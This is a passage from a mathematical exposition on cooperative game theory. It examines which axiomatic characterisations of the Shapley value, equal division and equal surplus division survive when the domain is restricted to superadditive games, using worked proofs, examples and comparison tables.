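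A smaller domain usually weakens an axiom, but here it strengthens the null player axiom, because there are fewer possible games in which a player must be null to count as null. More players therefore count as null.

In some cases, no rule can satisfy the axiom. In Housman's six-player example, we know only the worths of coalitions of sizes 1, 2, 5 and 6. In the two games below, single players earn 0 and superadditivity determines all the unknown worths.

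- In u_12, a coalition wins if it contains players 1 and 2. An unknown coalition that contains both must earn 1, because the pair already does and v(N) is only 1. A coalition without player 1 is part of 23456, which earns 0, so it earns 0 as well. The same holds without player 2.
- In the other game, a coalition wins if it contains at least two of the players 1, 2 and 3. If it does, it contains a winning pair and earns 1. If it does not, the remaining players include a winning pair, so they already earn all of v(N) and the coalition earns 0.

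Player 6 is null in both games. We can now use Housman's formula to find β_2. We start with the game u_12345, where player 6 is also null. His payoff there is (1 − β_5)/6, so β_5 = 1.

In u_12, three of the five coalitions of size 5 that contain player 6 win, and so does the one that does not contain him. This gives A_5 − B_5 = 3/5 − 1 = −2/5. None of the pairs with player 6 wins, and one of the ten pairs without him does, so A_2 − B_2 = −1/10. His payoff is zero only if

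1 − 2/5 − β_2/10 = 0, which gives β_2 = 6.

In the other game, all coalitions of size 5 win, so their averages cancel out. Three of the ten pairs without player 6 win. His payoff is zero only if

1 − 3β_2/10 = 0, which gives β_2 = 10/3.

No value of β_2 satisfies both equations, so no linear and symmetric rule satisfies the null player axiom.

This is surprising because both games have only one superadditive completion, and one could simply use its Shapley value. The problem is that no linear formula based only on the known worths gives this answer in every such game. Housman also has a numerical example with the same known sizes:

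| Coalitions | Worth |
|---|---|
| Single players | 0 |
| Player 1 with 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 90 |
| Players 1 and 6 | 60 |
| Two of the players 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 30 |
| Player 6 with 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 0 |
| Five players including player 1 | 120 |
| The other five players | 60 |
| All six | 120 |

Superadditivity again determines the rest. For example, {1, 2, 3, 6} earns at least 90 + 0 because it contains the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 6}, and at most 120 − 30 because {4, 5} earns 30, so it earns exactly 90. The Shapley value of the completed game is (62, 14, 14, 14, 14, 2). The reduced Shapley value, which sets β_m = 1 for every known size and leaves out unknown sizes, gives (41, 17, 17, 17, 17, 11).

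When a coalition's worth is unknown, superadditivity often narrows it to a range instead of a single number. *Reducing Optimism Bias in Incomplete Cooperative Games* (2024) describes these ranges with a lower and an upper game, which give the smallest and largest possible worths.

Housman proves that if the known sizes include 1 and n − 1, a rule exists on the superadditive domain only if the known sizes other than 1 form an unbroken run up to n. The rule is then unique. It gives each player his own worth, then applies the reduced Shapley value to the game left after subtracting those worths. If size n − 1 is unknown, at most one rule exists, but no general condition for its existence is known. With five players and known sizes 1, 2 and 5, a rule exists with the unusual weights β_1 = β_2 = 2.

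For size-monotonic games, by contrast, Housman proves that exactly one rule satisfies the axioms whenever the known sizes include 1. In these games, after we subtract the individual worths, a larger coalition never earns less than a smaller one, even if they have no members in common. The two games that caused the contradiction are not size-monotonic, because {1, 2} wins in both but the larger coalition {3, 4, 5} loses.

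A different game determines β_2. Let single players and pairs that include player 1 earn 0, and let all other pairs and all larger coalitions earn 1. Player 1 is null, so his payoff of (1 − β_2)/6 must be 0, which gives β_2 = 1. This game is size-monotonic but not superadditive, because the pairs 23 and 45 earn a total of 2 separately but only 1 together.

Housman's theorem gives the reduced Shapley value as the rule for size-monotonic games, but this is correct only if single players earn 0 or all worths are known. Suppose we know only the worths of single players and of the grand coalition, and that v(1) = v(N) = 1 while the others earn 0 alone. The other players are null, but the reduced Shapley value gives player 1 only 2/n. One has to subtract the individual worths before applying it and add them back afterwards, as on the superadditive domain.

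The table shows how many linear, symmetric and efficient rules satisfy the null player axiom with six players.

| Known sizes | All games | Zero-monotonic | Superadditive | Convex | Size-monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6 | many | one | one | one | one |
| 1, 5, 6 | many | one | one | none | one |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | many | none | none | none | one |
| all | one | one | one | one | one |

Knowing the worths of more coalitions can therefore leave no rule that satisfies Shapley's axioms. On the superadditive domain, the axioms single out one rule when we know the worths of coalitions of sizes 1, 5 and 6. If we also know the worths of the 15 pairs, we can identify more players as null, and no linear and symmetric rule gives all of them zero. Housman suggests that linearity may be too strong a requirement. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) instead treats a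 game with missing coalitions as a game in its own right, and extends the Shapley value to such games if the coalitions present satisfy a condition called full span.

For superadditive games, Housman advises finding the worth of each single player and of every coalition at or above a chosen size. With six players, covering sizes 1, 5 and 6 takes only 13 of the 63 possible studies.

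## What separates equal division and equal surplus division from the Shapley value on each domain?

The Shapley value, equal division and equal surplus division all satisfy efficiency, equal treatment and additivity, so another axiom has to separate them. On the domain of all games, an axiom that fixes what a certain type of player gets can single out each rule. For the Shapley value, the axiom gives nothing to null players. For equal division, it applies to players who prevent any coalition they join from earning anything. For equal surplus division, it applies to players who prevent any coalition they join from earning more than its members would alone. Superadditivity limits how such players can affect a game, so it also changes which rules these axioms exclude.

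### Nullifying players

A player is nullifying if every coalition that contains him earns 0. Van den Brink (2007) proved in *Null or Nullifying Players* that equal division is the only rule on the domain of all games that satisfies Shapley's axioms when we require a payoff of zero for nullifying players instead of null players. A short proof uses the games e_S, in which coalition S earns 1 and every other coalition earns 0.

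1. If S is not N, the players outside S are nullifying in d·e_S, so they get 0.
2. The members of S are interchangeable and their payoffs add up to 0, so they get 0 too.
3. In d·e_N all players are interchangeable, so each gets d/n.
4. Any game v is the sum of the games v(S)·e_S. By additivity, each player gets v(N)/n.

With three players, e_12 is not superadditive because the pair 12 loses its worth when player 3 joins, so we need the previous section's difference argument, which extends an additive rule from superadditive games to all games. For the extended rule to satisfy the new axiom, every game in which player i is nullifying must be a difference of two superadditive games in which i is also nullifying.

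Let z_i be the game in which every non-empty coalition without i earns −1 and every coalition with i earns 0. Merging any two non-empty coalitions in z_i raises their total by exactly 1. So if i is nullifying in a game w, then w + c·z_i is superadditive for large enough c. The game w is the difference between w + c·z_i and c·z_i. Player i gets 0 in both games, so the extended rule gives i 0 in w. The extended rule therefore satisfies van den Brink's axioms on all games, so it is equal division.

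Both games are strictly superadditive for large c, so the theorem also holds on the strictly superadditive domain, where Shapley's axioms do not determine a unique rule. Strictly superadditive games have no null players, but they can have nullifying players.

The nullifying player axiom has a different meaning on the smaller domain. In e_12, players 1 and 2 earn 1 together but nothing once player 3 joins them. The Shapley value is (1/6, 1/6, −1/3), so player 3 gets a negative payoff for the loss he causes, while equal division gives everyone 0. The axiom therefore protects player 3 from a negative payoff.

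In a superadditive game, a nullifying player i can only cancel losses, because superadditivity requires v(S) ≤ v(S ∪ {i}) = 0 for any coalition S without him. Suppose players 1 and 2 owe a bill of 1, whether they act separately or together, and player 3 can have it cancelled for any coalition he joins. Then v(1) = v(2) = v(12) = −1, and every coalition with player 3 earns 0. The Shapley value gives player 3 his average contribution, 2/3, and gives the others −1/3 each. Equal division again gives everyone 0, but here the axiom denies player 3 a reward, and an argument for sparing players who harm a group does not justify denying it.

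The theorem also depends on games with losses. If a superadditive game has only non-negative worths, it can have a nullifying player only when every worth is 0. On this domain, which includes the glove market and the majority game, the nullifying player axiom therefore applies only to the zero game, and the Shapley value satisfies all of van den Brink's axioms.

### Nullifying players without additivity

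Another of van den Brink's theorems drops additivity and requires that player i's payoff stay the same when a game in which he is nullifying is added. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, restate this axiom as nullifying player neutrality: player i gets the same payoff whichever of two games is added, provided he is nullifying in both and the grand coalition earns the same in both. The two versions are equivalent because one of the added games can be the zero game. On the domain of all games, equal division is the only rule that satisfies either version together with efficiency and equal treatment.

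This theorem also holds on the superadditive domain. Suppose first that two superadditive games v and v′ differ only in the worths of coalitions without player i. Player i is nullifying in v′ − v, so a = v′ − v + c·z_i is superadditive for large c. Since v′ + c·z_i = v + a, player i gets the same payoff in v and v′ by the axiom. Player i's payoff can therefore depend only on the worths of coalitions that contain i.

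Set the worth of every non-empty coalition except N to −M, where M is very large. All players are interchangeable, so each gets v(N)/n. Restore the original worths one coalition at a time, larger coalitions before the smaller ones they contain. Every intermediate game is superadditive, because splitting a coalition greatly lowers the total worth if any part is still at −M.

At each stage, consider the restored coalitions that contain no smaller restored coalition. A player outside one of these coalitions gets v(N)/n by induction, because undoing that coalition's restoration would not change his payoff. The remaining players belong to every restored coalition, so they are interchangeable, and by efficiency each also gets v(N)/n. Basteck and Huettner's axiom against reallocating worth also leads to equal division on superadditive games.

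### Dummifying players

Casajus and Huettner call a player i dummifying if every coalition that contains him earns the sum of its members' individual worths. They prove that, on the domain of all games, equal surplus division is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, equal treatment and additivity and gives each dummifying player his individual worth, v({i}).

With three or more players, the theorem fails on the superadditive domain. Suppose player i is dummifying in a superadditive game, and let T be any coalition without him.

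1. By superadditivity, T earns at least the sum of its members' individual worths.
2. Because i is dummifying, T ∪ {i} earns exactly that sum plus v({i}).
3. By superadditivity, T ∪ {i} earns at least v(T) + v({i}), so v(T) is at most the sum in step 1.

If a superadditive game has a dummifying player, every coalition earns exactly the sum of its members' individual worths, so the game is additive. On superadditive games, the dummifying player axiom therefore requires only that each player get his own worth in additive games. The Shapley value satisfies this, since a player in an additive game always contributes his own worth. Both the Shapley value and equal surplus division satisfy all four axioms, but they differ in the three-player game u_12, where the Shapley value is (½, ½, 0) and equal surplus division gives (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

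Van den Brink's earlier characterisation of equal surplus division fails on superadditive games for the same reason. It applies the nullifying player axiom only to games where single players earn 0, and adds an invariance axiom. Under invariance, if each player i brings an extra b_i to every coalition he joins, his payoff rises by b_i. In a superadditive game where single players earn 0, no coalition earns less than 0. If the game also has a nullifying player, no coalition can earn more than 0, so every coalition earns exactly 0. The Shapley value gives every player 0 in that game and also satisfies invariance, so the axioms do not exclude it.

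Many other rules also remain. Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2025) show in *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* that in an additive game, every efficient, linear and symmetric rule gives each player a weighted average of his own worth and the players' average worth, with weights that may be negative. The dummifying player axiom requires all the weight to be on his own worth. In Housman's formula from the previous section, the n − 1 numbers β_m must then add up to n − 1, which leaves n − 2 of them free.

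The axioms that single out equal surplus division on all games also allow another rule on superadditive games. Equal surplus division puts the whole n − 1 on β_1, while this other rule puts it on β_{n−1}. It first gives each player the amount by which v(N) exceeds what the others could earn without him, then divides the remainder equally. In u_12 the first amounts are 1, 1 and 0. Their sum exceeds v(N) by 1, so the rule subtracts ⅓ from each player. The payoffs are (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), which leaves player 3 with a negative payoff even though he is a null player.

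Funaki and colleagues use consistency axioms to separate the Shapley value, equal surplus division and the rule just described on the domain of all games. They fix some players' payoffs and cancel those players' contributions while keeping them in the game. The other players must then get the same payoffs as before. A different way of adjusting the coalitions' worths singles out each rule.

Casajus and Huettner's theorem does hold on the larger cohesive domain. Suppose that in a three-player game every coalition earns 0 except {1, 2}, which loses 1. Player 3 is dummifying, and the game is cohesive because no partition earns more than 0. The Shapley value gives ⅓ to player 3, which the axiom rules out.

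The general proof uses the game in which coalitions without i earn −1 if they have at least two members, and all other coalitions earn 0. If i is dummifying in some game, adding a large multiple of this game to it produces a cohesive game in which i is still dummifying. The difference argument then leaves only equal surplus division. Restricting the domain further, from cohesive to superadditive games, removes the cases in which the axiom excludes the Shapley value.

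### Mixtures of the two egalitarian rules

Shan and Kang (2026), in *Three characterizations of the weighted center of imputations value*, connect the theorems about nullifying and dummifying players through a value that first gives each player a fraction α of his own worth and then divides the rest of v(N) equally. This value is equal division when α = 0 and equal surplus division when α = 1. Shan and Kang also allow a different fraction for each player, but a common fraction is enough to show the effect of the domain.

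Player i is α-dummifying if every coalition containing i earns α times the sum of its members' individual worths. On the domain of all games, the rule corresponding to α is the only one that satisfies efficiency, equal treatment and additivity and gives each such player α·v({i}).

On the superadditive domain, this theorem holds for every α below 1 but fails at α = 1. The difference argument requires a game in which i is α-dummifying and every merger produces a gain. One such game is (1 − α)·z_i + α·m, where m is the additive game in which player i is worth 0 and every other player −1. Any merger in this game gains 1 − α. With three players, the Shapley value gives player i a payoff of 2(1 − α)/3, but the axiom requires 0. At α = 0.9 the gap is about 0.07, and at α = 1 both the gap and the gain from merging are zero.

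Another theorem by Shan and Kang characterises the same rules without additivity. For α = 1, it requires individual rationality in every game where v(N) is at least the sum of the individual worths. It also requires that raising v(N) by t, with all other worths unchanged, raise every payoff by t/n. The Shapley value always satisfies this second condition, because the change affects only the grand coalition's dividend. On the domain of all games, it violates the first, as the coordinator game shows. On superadditive games, however, the Shapley value is individually rational, so it satisfies both axioms and the theorem fails there.

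### Making a player null

One can still single out equal surplus division on the superadditive domain by using an axiom about how payoffs change when a player stops contributing. Ferrières (2016), in *Nullified equal loss property and equal division values*, considers replacing a game v by one in which player h is null, so that every coalition containing h earns only what it would earn without h. The nullified equal loss axiom requires all the other players' payoffs to change by the same amount.

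With at least three players, equal surplus division is the only rule that satisfies this axiom, is efficient, and gives each player i a payoff of v({i}) in additive games. Ferrières states the theorem for all games, but it also holds on superadditive games, because making a player null preserves superadditivity. The following proof uses only superadditive games.

1. To compare players i and j, make all the other players null. By the axiom, this leaves the difference between i's and j's payoffs unchanged.
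2. Let l be one of the null players. If j becomes null as well, only i contributes, so i gets v({i}) and l gets 0. Before that change, i must therefore also have received v({i}) more than l.
3. By the same reasoning, j received v({j}) more than l. The difference between i's and j's payoffs is therefore v({i}) − v({j}).
4. These differences and efficiency determine all the payoffs, and they are those of equal surplus division.

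The Shapley value violates nullified equal loss in the three-player game u_12. If player 1 becomes null, no coalition earns anything, so player 2 loses ½ while player 3 loses nothing. Under equal surplus division, players 2 and 3 each lose ⅓.

Ferrières also introduces superadditive monotonicity, which requires non-negative payoffs in every game that is both superadditive and monotone. All three main rules satisfy it, because monotonicity makes marginal contributions and individual worths non-negative, and superadditivity makes the surplus non-negative. Narrowing the domain from all games to superadditive games does not weaken the axiom, since it applies only to superadditive games in either case.

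An older axiom by Robert Weber requires non-negative payoffs in all monotone games. Equal surplus division violates it on the unrestricted domain. In the game with two smoke detectors, each detector is worth ½ and so is the pair. If a third feature that the model does not use is added, equal surplus division gives (⅓, ⅓, −1/6), so the unused feature gets a negative payoff. On the superadditive domain, Weber's axiom and Ferrières's axiom are the same.

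Ferrières combines superadditive monotonicity with efficiency, additivity, nullified equal loss and desirability. Desirability requires that a player who contributes at least as much as another to every coalition get at least as much. The rules that satisfy all five axioms are exactly the mixtures

λ·ED + (1 − λ)·ESD, with λ between 0 and 1.

In the game u_1, everyone except player 1 gets λ/n, which superadditive monotonicity requires to be non-negative, so λ ≥ 0. Player 1 gets λ/n + 1 − λ, which desirability requires to be at least λ/n, so λ ≤ 1. This characterisation also holds on the superadditive domain, because additive games fix λ and nullified equal loss determines the other payoffs.

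One of Ferrières's applications shows why a community might want such a mixture. People agree how to divide the output from a common resource, then each chooses how much effort to put into using it. Suppose three fishers catch 12 − x fish per unit of effort when their total effort is x, and each unit of effort costs the equivalent of 4 fish. Their joint profit is highest at x = 4. If everyone keeps his own catch, as under equal surplus division, total effort is 6 and they overfish. Under equal division nobody fishes, because each fisher bears the full cost of his effort but gets only a third of what it adds. If they pool half of each catch and share it equally (λ = ½), total effort is 4, which maximizes joint profit. These games are additive, so the Shapley value could replace equal surplus division without changing any payoff.

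### Mixtures with the Shapley value

One can also mix equal division with the Shapley value instead of with equal surplus division. This gives null players a share, which some people consider fairer. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues point out that the null player axiom could justify excluding unemployed people from any share of national income. *Blend-in fairness and equal split* (Dimitrov and Sun, 2025) reports that experiments by de Clippel and Rozen support equal treatment and additivity, but that participants gave null players payoffs significantly different from zero.

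An axiom from another 2013 paper by Casajus and Huettner requires a null player's payoff to be non-negative whenever v(N) ≥ 0. On the domain of all games, the only rules that satisfy this axiom along with efficiency, linearity and equal treatment are α·ED + (1 − α)·Sh with α ≥ 0. This theorem fails on the superadditive domain if there are three or more players, because equal surplus division also satisfies all four axioms there but is not of this form. It gives a null player an equal share of the surplus, which is never negative in a superadditive game.

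Null player neutrality, the main axiom of Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues, does separate the rules on both domains. If player i is null in two games w and u, and the grand coalition earns the same in both, the axiom requires that i get the same payoff in v + w as in v + u for any game v. Equal surplus division violates this. Player 3 is null in u_1 and u_12, and the grand coalition earns 1 in both, but he gets 0 in u_1 and ⅓ in u_12.

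With at least three players, the rules that satisfy efficiency, linearity, equal treatment and null player neutrality are exactly those of the form α·ED + (1 − α)·Sh, for any real number α. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues prove this for all games. Their uniqueness proof applies neutrality only to unanimity games, so it also works on the superadditive domain.

They also show that, on the domain of all games, a linear rule that gives null players non-negative payoffs when v(N) ≥ 0 must satisfy null player neutrality. The proof uses the game w − u, in which player i is null and the grand coalition earns 0. But w − u may not be superadditive, and the implication fails on the superadditive domain, where equal surplus division is a counterexample.

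Feys fixes the weight by requiring that a null player get ε·v(N)/n. With efficiency, linearity and equal treatment, this leaves only ε·ED + (1 − ε)·Sh, again on both domains. Feys also shows that under an efficient, linear and symmetric rule, ε can vary with the size of T in the unanimity games u_T. Equal surplus division sets ε = 0 when T has one member and ε = 1 when T is larger. It therefore assigns what each player earns alone to that player, as the Shapley value does, and splits the gains from cooperation equally among all players, as equal division does.

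### Fitting in with the other players

Dimitrov and Sun separate equal division from equal surplus division and the Shapley value with blend-in fairness, an axiom that applies only to superadditive games. It requires player i to get the same payoff in any two such games that differ only in the names of the other players and in what i can earn alone. They argue that people who want to fit in with others will care more about the larger groups they can join than about what they can earn alone.

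In the example, player 3 is a foreign investor with 100 units of capital and a technology that doubles whatever he invests. Players 1 and 2 are domestic investors with 10 and 20 units, and any coalition with player 3 and at least one of them can double all its capital. Alone, player 3 may invest only 40 units, so he ends up with 140. In another version, players 1 and 2 swap their capital and player 3 may invest only 30 units alone, so he ends up with 130.

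| Player 3's payoff | 40 units allowed alone | 30 units allowed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 195 | 191⅔ |
| Equal surplus division | 170 | 163⅓ |
| Equal division | 86⅔ | 86⅔ |

Blend-in fairness excludes the first two rules because they depend on what player 3 can earn alone. But equal division gives him much less than 140, so he has a reason to refuse to cooperate if he can.

Dimitrov and Sun prove that, on all games and on cohesive games, only equal division satisfies blend-in fairness, additivity and two weak axioms. One of the weak axioms requires equal payoffs of v(N)/n if all players are interchangeable, and the other gives a null player 0 if v(N) = 0. The difference argument extends the result to superadditive games. If player i is null and v(N) = 0, we can make the game superadditive by adding a large multiple of the game in which a coalition earns −1 if it contains some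 but not all of the other players, and 0 otherwise. Player i is also null in the added game, and the grand coalition earns 0 in it.

### Strictly superadditive games

With no null players or additive games on the strictly superadditive domain, many of these axioms exclude nothing there. Nullified equal loss never applies either, because making a player null leads out of the domain. Blend-in fairness still applies, but without null players it no longer singles out equal division. With three players, for example, consider the rule that gives player i

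⅓ · [ v(N) + A_2(i) − B_2(i) ],

where A_2(i) is the average worth of the pairs that contain him and B_2(i) is the worth of the pair that does not. This rule ignores his own worth and satisfies Dimitrov and Sun's other axioms on strictly superadditive games.

The table shows where each list of axioms characterises the stated rule or family when there are at least three players.

| Axioms | Rule or family | All games | Superadditive | Strictly superadditive |
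|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, equal treatment, additivity, null player | Shapley value | yes | yes | no |
| The same with nullifying players | Equal division | yes | yes | yes |
| The same with dummifying players | Equal surplus division | yes | no | no |
| Efficiency, nullified equal loss, own worths in additive games | Equal surplus division | yes | yes | no |
| Efficiency, equal treatment, linearity, null player neutrality | α·ED + (1 − α)·Sh | yes | yes | no |
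| The same, but with non-negative payoffs for null players if v(N) ≥ 0 instead of neutrality | α·ED + (1 − α)·Sh, α ≥ 0 | yes | no | no |
| Blend-in fairness, additivity and the two weak axioms | Equal division | yes | yes | no |

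## Do theorems based on monotonicity and manipulation survive?

Most of the characterisations so far use additivity, which Basteck and Huettner consider technically useful but harder to justify than Shapley's other axioms. Some theorems replace it with conditions on how payoffs change when the game changes or some players misrepresent it. Each condition compares two games, so on the superadditive domain it applies only if both are superadditive.

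### Young's theorem

Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, equal treatment and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that a player's payoff does not fall if none of his marginal contributions falls. On the domain of all games, this axiom is compatible with ordinary efficiency, but Béal and colleagues showed that it conflicts with cohesive efficiency. Young added that his proof needs only a weaker axiom, which later authors call marginality and which requires a player to receive the same payoff in two games if his marginal contributions are the same in both.

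Young defined games as superadditive, so the proof had to stay within that domain.

1. For each coalition size, find the largest dividend in v and assign it to every coalition of that size. This gives a game s in which all players are interchangeable, so each gets s(N)/n.
2. The original game v equals s minus non-negative multiples of some unanimity games. The proof is by induction on the number of these subtracted terms.
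3. If player i is outside the coalition of some subtracted term, leave that term out. His contributions do not change, so neither does his payoff, and the induction hypothesis gives his payoff in the new game.
4. The remaining players belong to the coalitions of all the subtracted terms. They are therefore interchangeable in v and share equally what the others leave.

Leaving out a subtracted term adds a positive multiple of a unanimity game to v, which preserves superadditivity, so the same proof works on both domains.

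In the three-trader glove market, v = u_12 + u_13 − u_123. The largest dividend of a pair is 1, and giving every pair this dividend produces the symmetric game s = u_12 + u_13 + u_23 − u_123, so v = s − u_23. The three players together earn 2 in s, so by symmetry each gets 2/3. Player 1 is outside the coalition {2,3}, so subtracting u_23 doesn't change his marginal contributions, and he also gets 2/3 in v. Players 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so they split the remaining 1/3 equally and get 1/6 each.

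On both domains, marginality follows from additivity and the null player axiom. If player i makes the same marginal contributions in v and w, he is null in v − w. This game can be written as P − Q, where P and Q are superadditive games in which he is also null. Since v + Q = w + P and he gets zero in both P and Q, additivity implies that he gets the same payoff in v and w.

This argument fails for strictly superadditive games, which have no null players. Equal division satisfies all of Shapley's axioms there, so those axioms no longer single out the Shapley value. But equal division violates marginality. If one player's contribution to every coalition he joins rises by 1, equal division raises everyone's payoff by 1/n, although nobody else contributes more. Young's axioms still single out the Shapley value on this domain. His proof works because adding unanimity games to a strictly superadditive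 game keeps it strictly superadditive.

### Pintér's chains of games

Pintér proves Young's theorem by making the players interchangeable one at a time. In his three-player example, single players earn 0, and the first row lists the worths of the larger coalitions in the original game v.

| Game | v(12) | v(13) | v(23) | v(123) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| w | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

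Player 2 makes the same contributions in v and w: he adds 0 on his own, 3 when he joins player 1, 2 when he joins player 3, and 2 when he joins both. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable in w. Player 3 makes the same contributions in w and z, and all three players are interchangeable in z.

Working backwards from z, where everyone gets 1, gives the Shapley values. By marginality, player 3 also gets 1 in w, where players 1 and 2 share the remaining 3 and get 3/2 each. By marginality again, player 2 gets 3/2 in v. A second chain, which makes players 1 and 3 interchangeable first, gives player 3 a payoff of 1/2 in v, so player 1 gets the remaining 1.

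This proof works only if the domain contains the next game in every chain. That is, for any game in the domain, any set S of interchangeable players and any player k outside S, the domain must contain a game in which k makes the same contributions as in the original game and is interchangeable with the members of S. Pintér shows that the classes of convex, zero-monotonic, monotone and additive games each meet this condition, as do the strict versions of the first three. The superadditive games also meet it when there are three players, because they are then the same as the zero-monotonic games.

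With four players, a chain can leave the superadditive domain. In Pintér's example, player 4 earns 10 alone and the others earn 0. Every pair earns 51, every group of three earns 62 and all four players together earn 103. Players 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable, and the game is superadditive, since two separate pairs earn a total of 102.

Player 4 contributes 10 alone, 51 to a single player, 11 to a pair and 41 to the other three. In the next game of the chain, he must make the same contributions and all four players must be interchangeable. Each single player must therefore earn 10, each pair 61, each group of three 72 and all four players 113. This is the only possible next game, and it is not superadditive, because two separate pairs earn a total of 122, more than the 113 that all four players earn together.

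Young's method still determines the payoffs, but through a different sequence of games, each formed by adding positive multiples of unanimity games to the previous one.

| Game | v(N) | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: the original game | 103 | 24.92 | 24.92 | 24.92 | 28.25 |
| b = a + 10(u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_123) | 143 | 38.25 | 38.25 | 38.25 | 28.25 |
| c = b + 10(u_24 + u_34) | 163 | 38.25 | 43.25 | 43.25 | 38.25 |
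| d = c + 10u_14 | 173 | 43.25 | 43.25 | 43.25 | 43.25 |

The calculation starts from the last row, d, where all players are interchangeable and get 43.25 each. Players 2 and 3 contribute the same in c as in d, so they keep 43.25 each, and players 1 and 4 split the rest of c equally, getting 38.25 each. Player 1 contributes the same in b as in c, so he keeps 38.25. Players 2 and 3 are interchangeable with him in b, so they also get 38.25 each, which leaves 28.25 for player 4. Player 4 keeps this amount in the original game, and the other three share the remaining 74.75.

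### Reallocating worth within a group

Strong monotonicity prevents a player from gaining by contributing less. Basteck and Huettner ask whether a group can gain by misrepresenting what its members contribute.

In the advertising example, search and email ads together have a worth of 40. Suppose 12 of this comes from follow-up emails triggered by searches. The managers of the two services could credit the 12 to email alone, which would raise email's own worth from −10 to 2. The worth of email and display ads together would also rise by 12, from 1 to 13, so display ads would still add the same amount to email. The combined Shapley value of search and email would not change.

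The managers might instead leave the worth of email and display ads at 1. Display ads would then add 12 less when they join email alone, which happens in one of the six orders of arrival. Their Shapley value would therefore fall by 2, and the total for search and email would rise by 2.

Basteck and Huettner define one axiom for each kind of manipulation. Let M be the group that manipulates the game.

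- Reallocation-proofness: M's total payoff must not rise if its own worth stays the same and outsiders still add the same amount to every part of M, including the empty one.
- Strong reallocation-proofness: M's total payoff must not rise if the only coalitions whose worths change are those that contain some but not all members of M.

Reversing a manipulation of either kind gives another of the same kind, so both axioms in fact require M's total to stay the same.

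Equal surplus division is not reallocation-proof. Suppose players 1 and 2 earn 10 together, all three players earn 16 and every other coalition earns 0. Players 1 and 2 can gain as a pair by reporting that player 1 could earn 8 alone, and therefore also 8 with player 3. The table also includes the nucleolus, a rule that makes the least satisfied coalition as satisfied as possible, then the next, and so on. A coalition's satisfaction is the amount its members receive above its worth.

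| Rule | True game | Pair's total | Reported game | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | (7, 7, 2) | 14 | (11, 3, 2) | 14 |
| Equal division | (5⅓, 5⅓, 5⅓) | 10⅔ | (5⅓, 5⅓, 5⅓) | 10⅔ |
| Equal surplus division | (5⅓, 5⅓, 5⅓) | 10⅔ | (10⅔, 2⅔, 2⅔) | 13⅓ |
| Nucleolus | (6½, 6½, 3) | 13 | (10⅔, 2⅔, 2⅔) | 13⅓ |

Both games are superadditive, so these two failures occur on both domains. But the domain limits how much the pair can gain. Under equal surplus division, the pair gains a third of whatever it claims player 1 could earn alone. It could claim 1,000 on the unrestricted domain, but at most 10 on the superadditive domain, because the pair earns only 10 together and player 2 earns nothing alone.

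Basteck and Huettner argue that the manipulations that remain possible in superadditive games are particularly hard to detect. If someone tests the claim that player 1 can earn 8 alone, player 2 can secretly help him and let him keep 8 of the 10 they earn. They could not back up a claim of 1,000 this way, because they earn only 10 together. Restricting the domain therefore rules out claims that a test could expose, but leaves those that outsiders most need a reallocation-proof rule to guard against.

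This reasoning does not carry over to prediction models, where the manipulator is the modeller. Basteck and Huettner imagine a pharmaceutical company that wants treatments to seem important in a model of patients' health. The company could redefine the treatment features to move some of the explanatory worth from one to another. A reallocation-proof rule would not reward this, but nobody can test what a feature could "earn" alone.

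### The strong axiom leads to equal division

Basteck and Huettner prove that, except with two players, equal division is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, equal treatment and strong reallocation-proofness. The theorem holds on both domains, but the proof for superadditive games is longer.

Applying the strong axiom to all players except i shows that player i's payoff can depend only on v({i}), v(N∖{i}) and v(N). The domain of all games includes a game with these same three worths in which all coalitions of the same size have equal worth. Player i gets v(N)/n in that game, and therefore also in v. The argument fails with two players, because N∖{i} is then also a single player and may have a different worth from i.

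That game may not be superadditive. Suppose v(1) = v(12) = v(13) = 10, v(123) = 12, and all other coalitions earn 0. If each player earned 10 alone, the three would earn 30 separately but only 12 together.

The proof therefore starts with the other players. For player 2, the three relevant worths are v(2) = 0, v(13) = 10 and v(123) = 12. They are the same in the superadditive game where each player alone earns 0, each pair earns 10 and all three together earn 12. Everyone gets 4 in that game, so player 2 gets 4 in the original one. So does player 3, which leaves 4 for player 1, even though he could earn 10 alone.

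The general proof first changes the game so that the players other than i are interchangeable. Basteck and Huettner's construction does not work if i alone has the lowest individual worth. It is enough to give each of the other players the same individual worth, no higher than either v({i}) or v(N∖{i})/(n − 1), and to let every coalition except N and N∖{i} earn the sum of its members' individual worths. The rest of the argument is the same as in the example.

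### The weaker axiom and the Shapley value

For efficient rules, reallocation-proofness is equivalent to constrained marginality. Reallocation-proofness requires that a coalition M cannot change its total payoff by reallocating worth among its members. Constrained marginality requires player i's payoff to stay the same if his marginal contributions and v(N) stay the same. If a rule is reallocation-proof and i's contributions and v(N) stay the same, the other players have only reallocated worth among themselves, so their total payoff stays the same and, by efficiency, so does i's. Conversely, if a rule satisfies constrained marginality and M reallocates worth internally, every outsider's contributions and v(N) stay the same. The outsiders' payoffs therefore stay the same and, by efficiency, so does M's total. The proof uses only the two games being compared, so the equivalence holds on both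 the superadditive and unrestricted domains.

Constrained marginality is weaker than marginality because it allows a player's payoff to depend on the total everyone earns. Equal division satisfies it.

Basteck and Huettner combine reallocation-proofness with weak coalitional monotonicity, an axiom Lin Zhou introduced in 1991. Under this axiom, if v(M) falls and no other worth changes, the total payoff of M's members must not rise. This prevents a group from gaining by under-reporting what it can earn.

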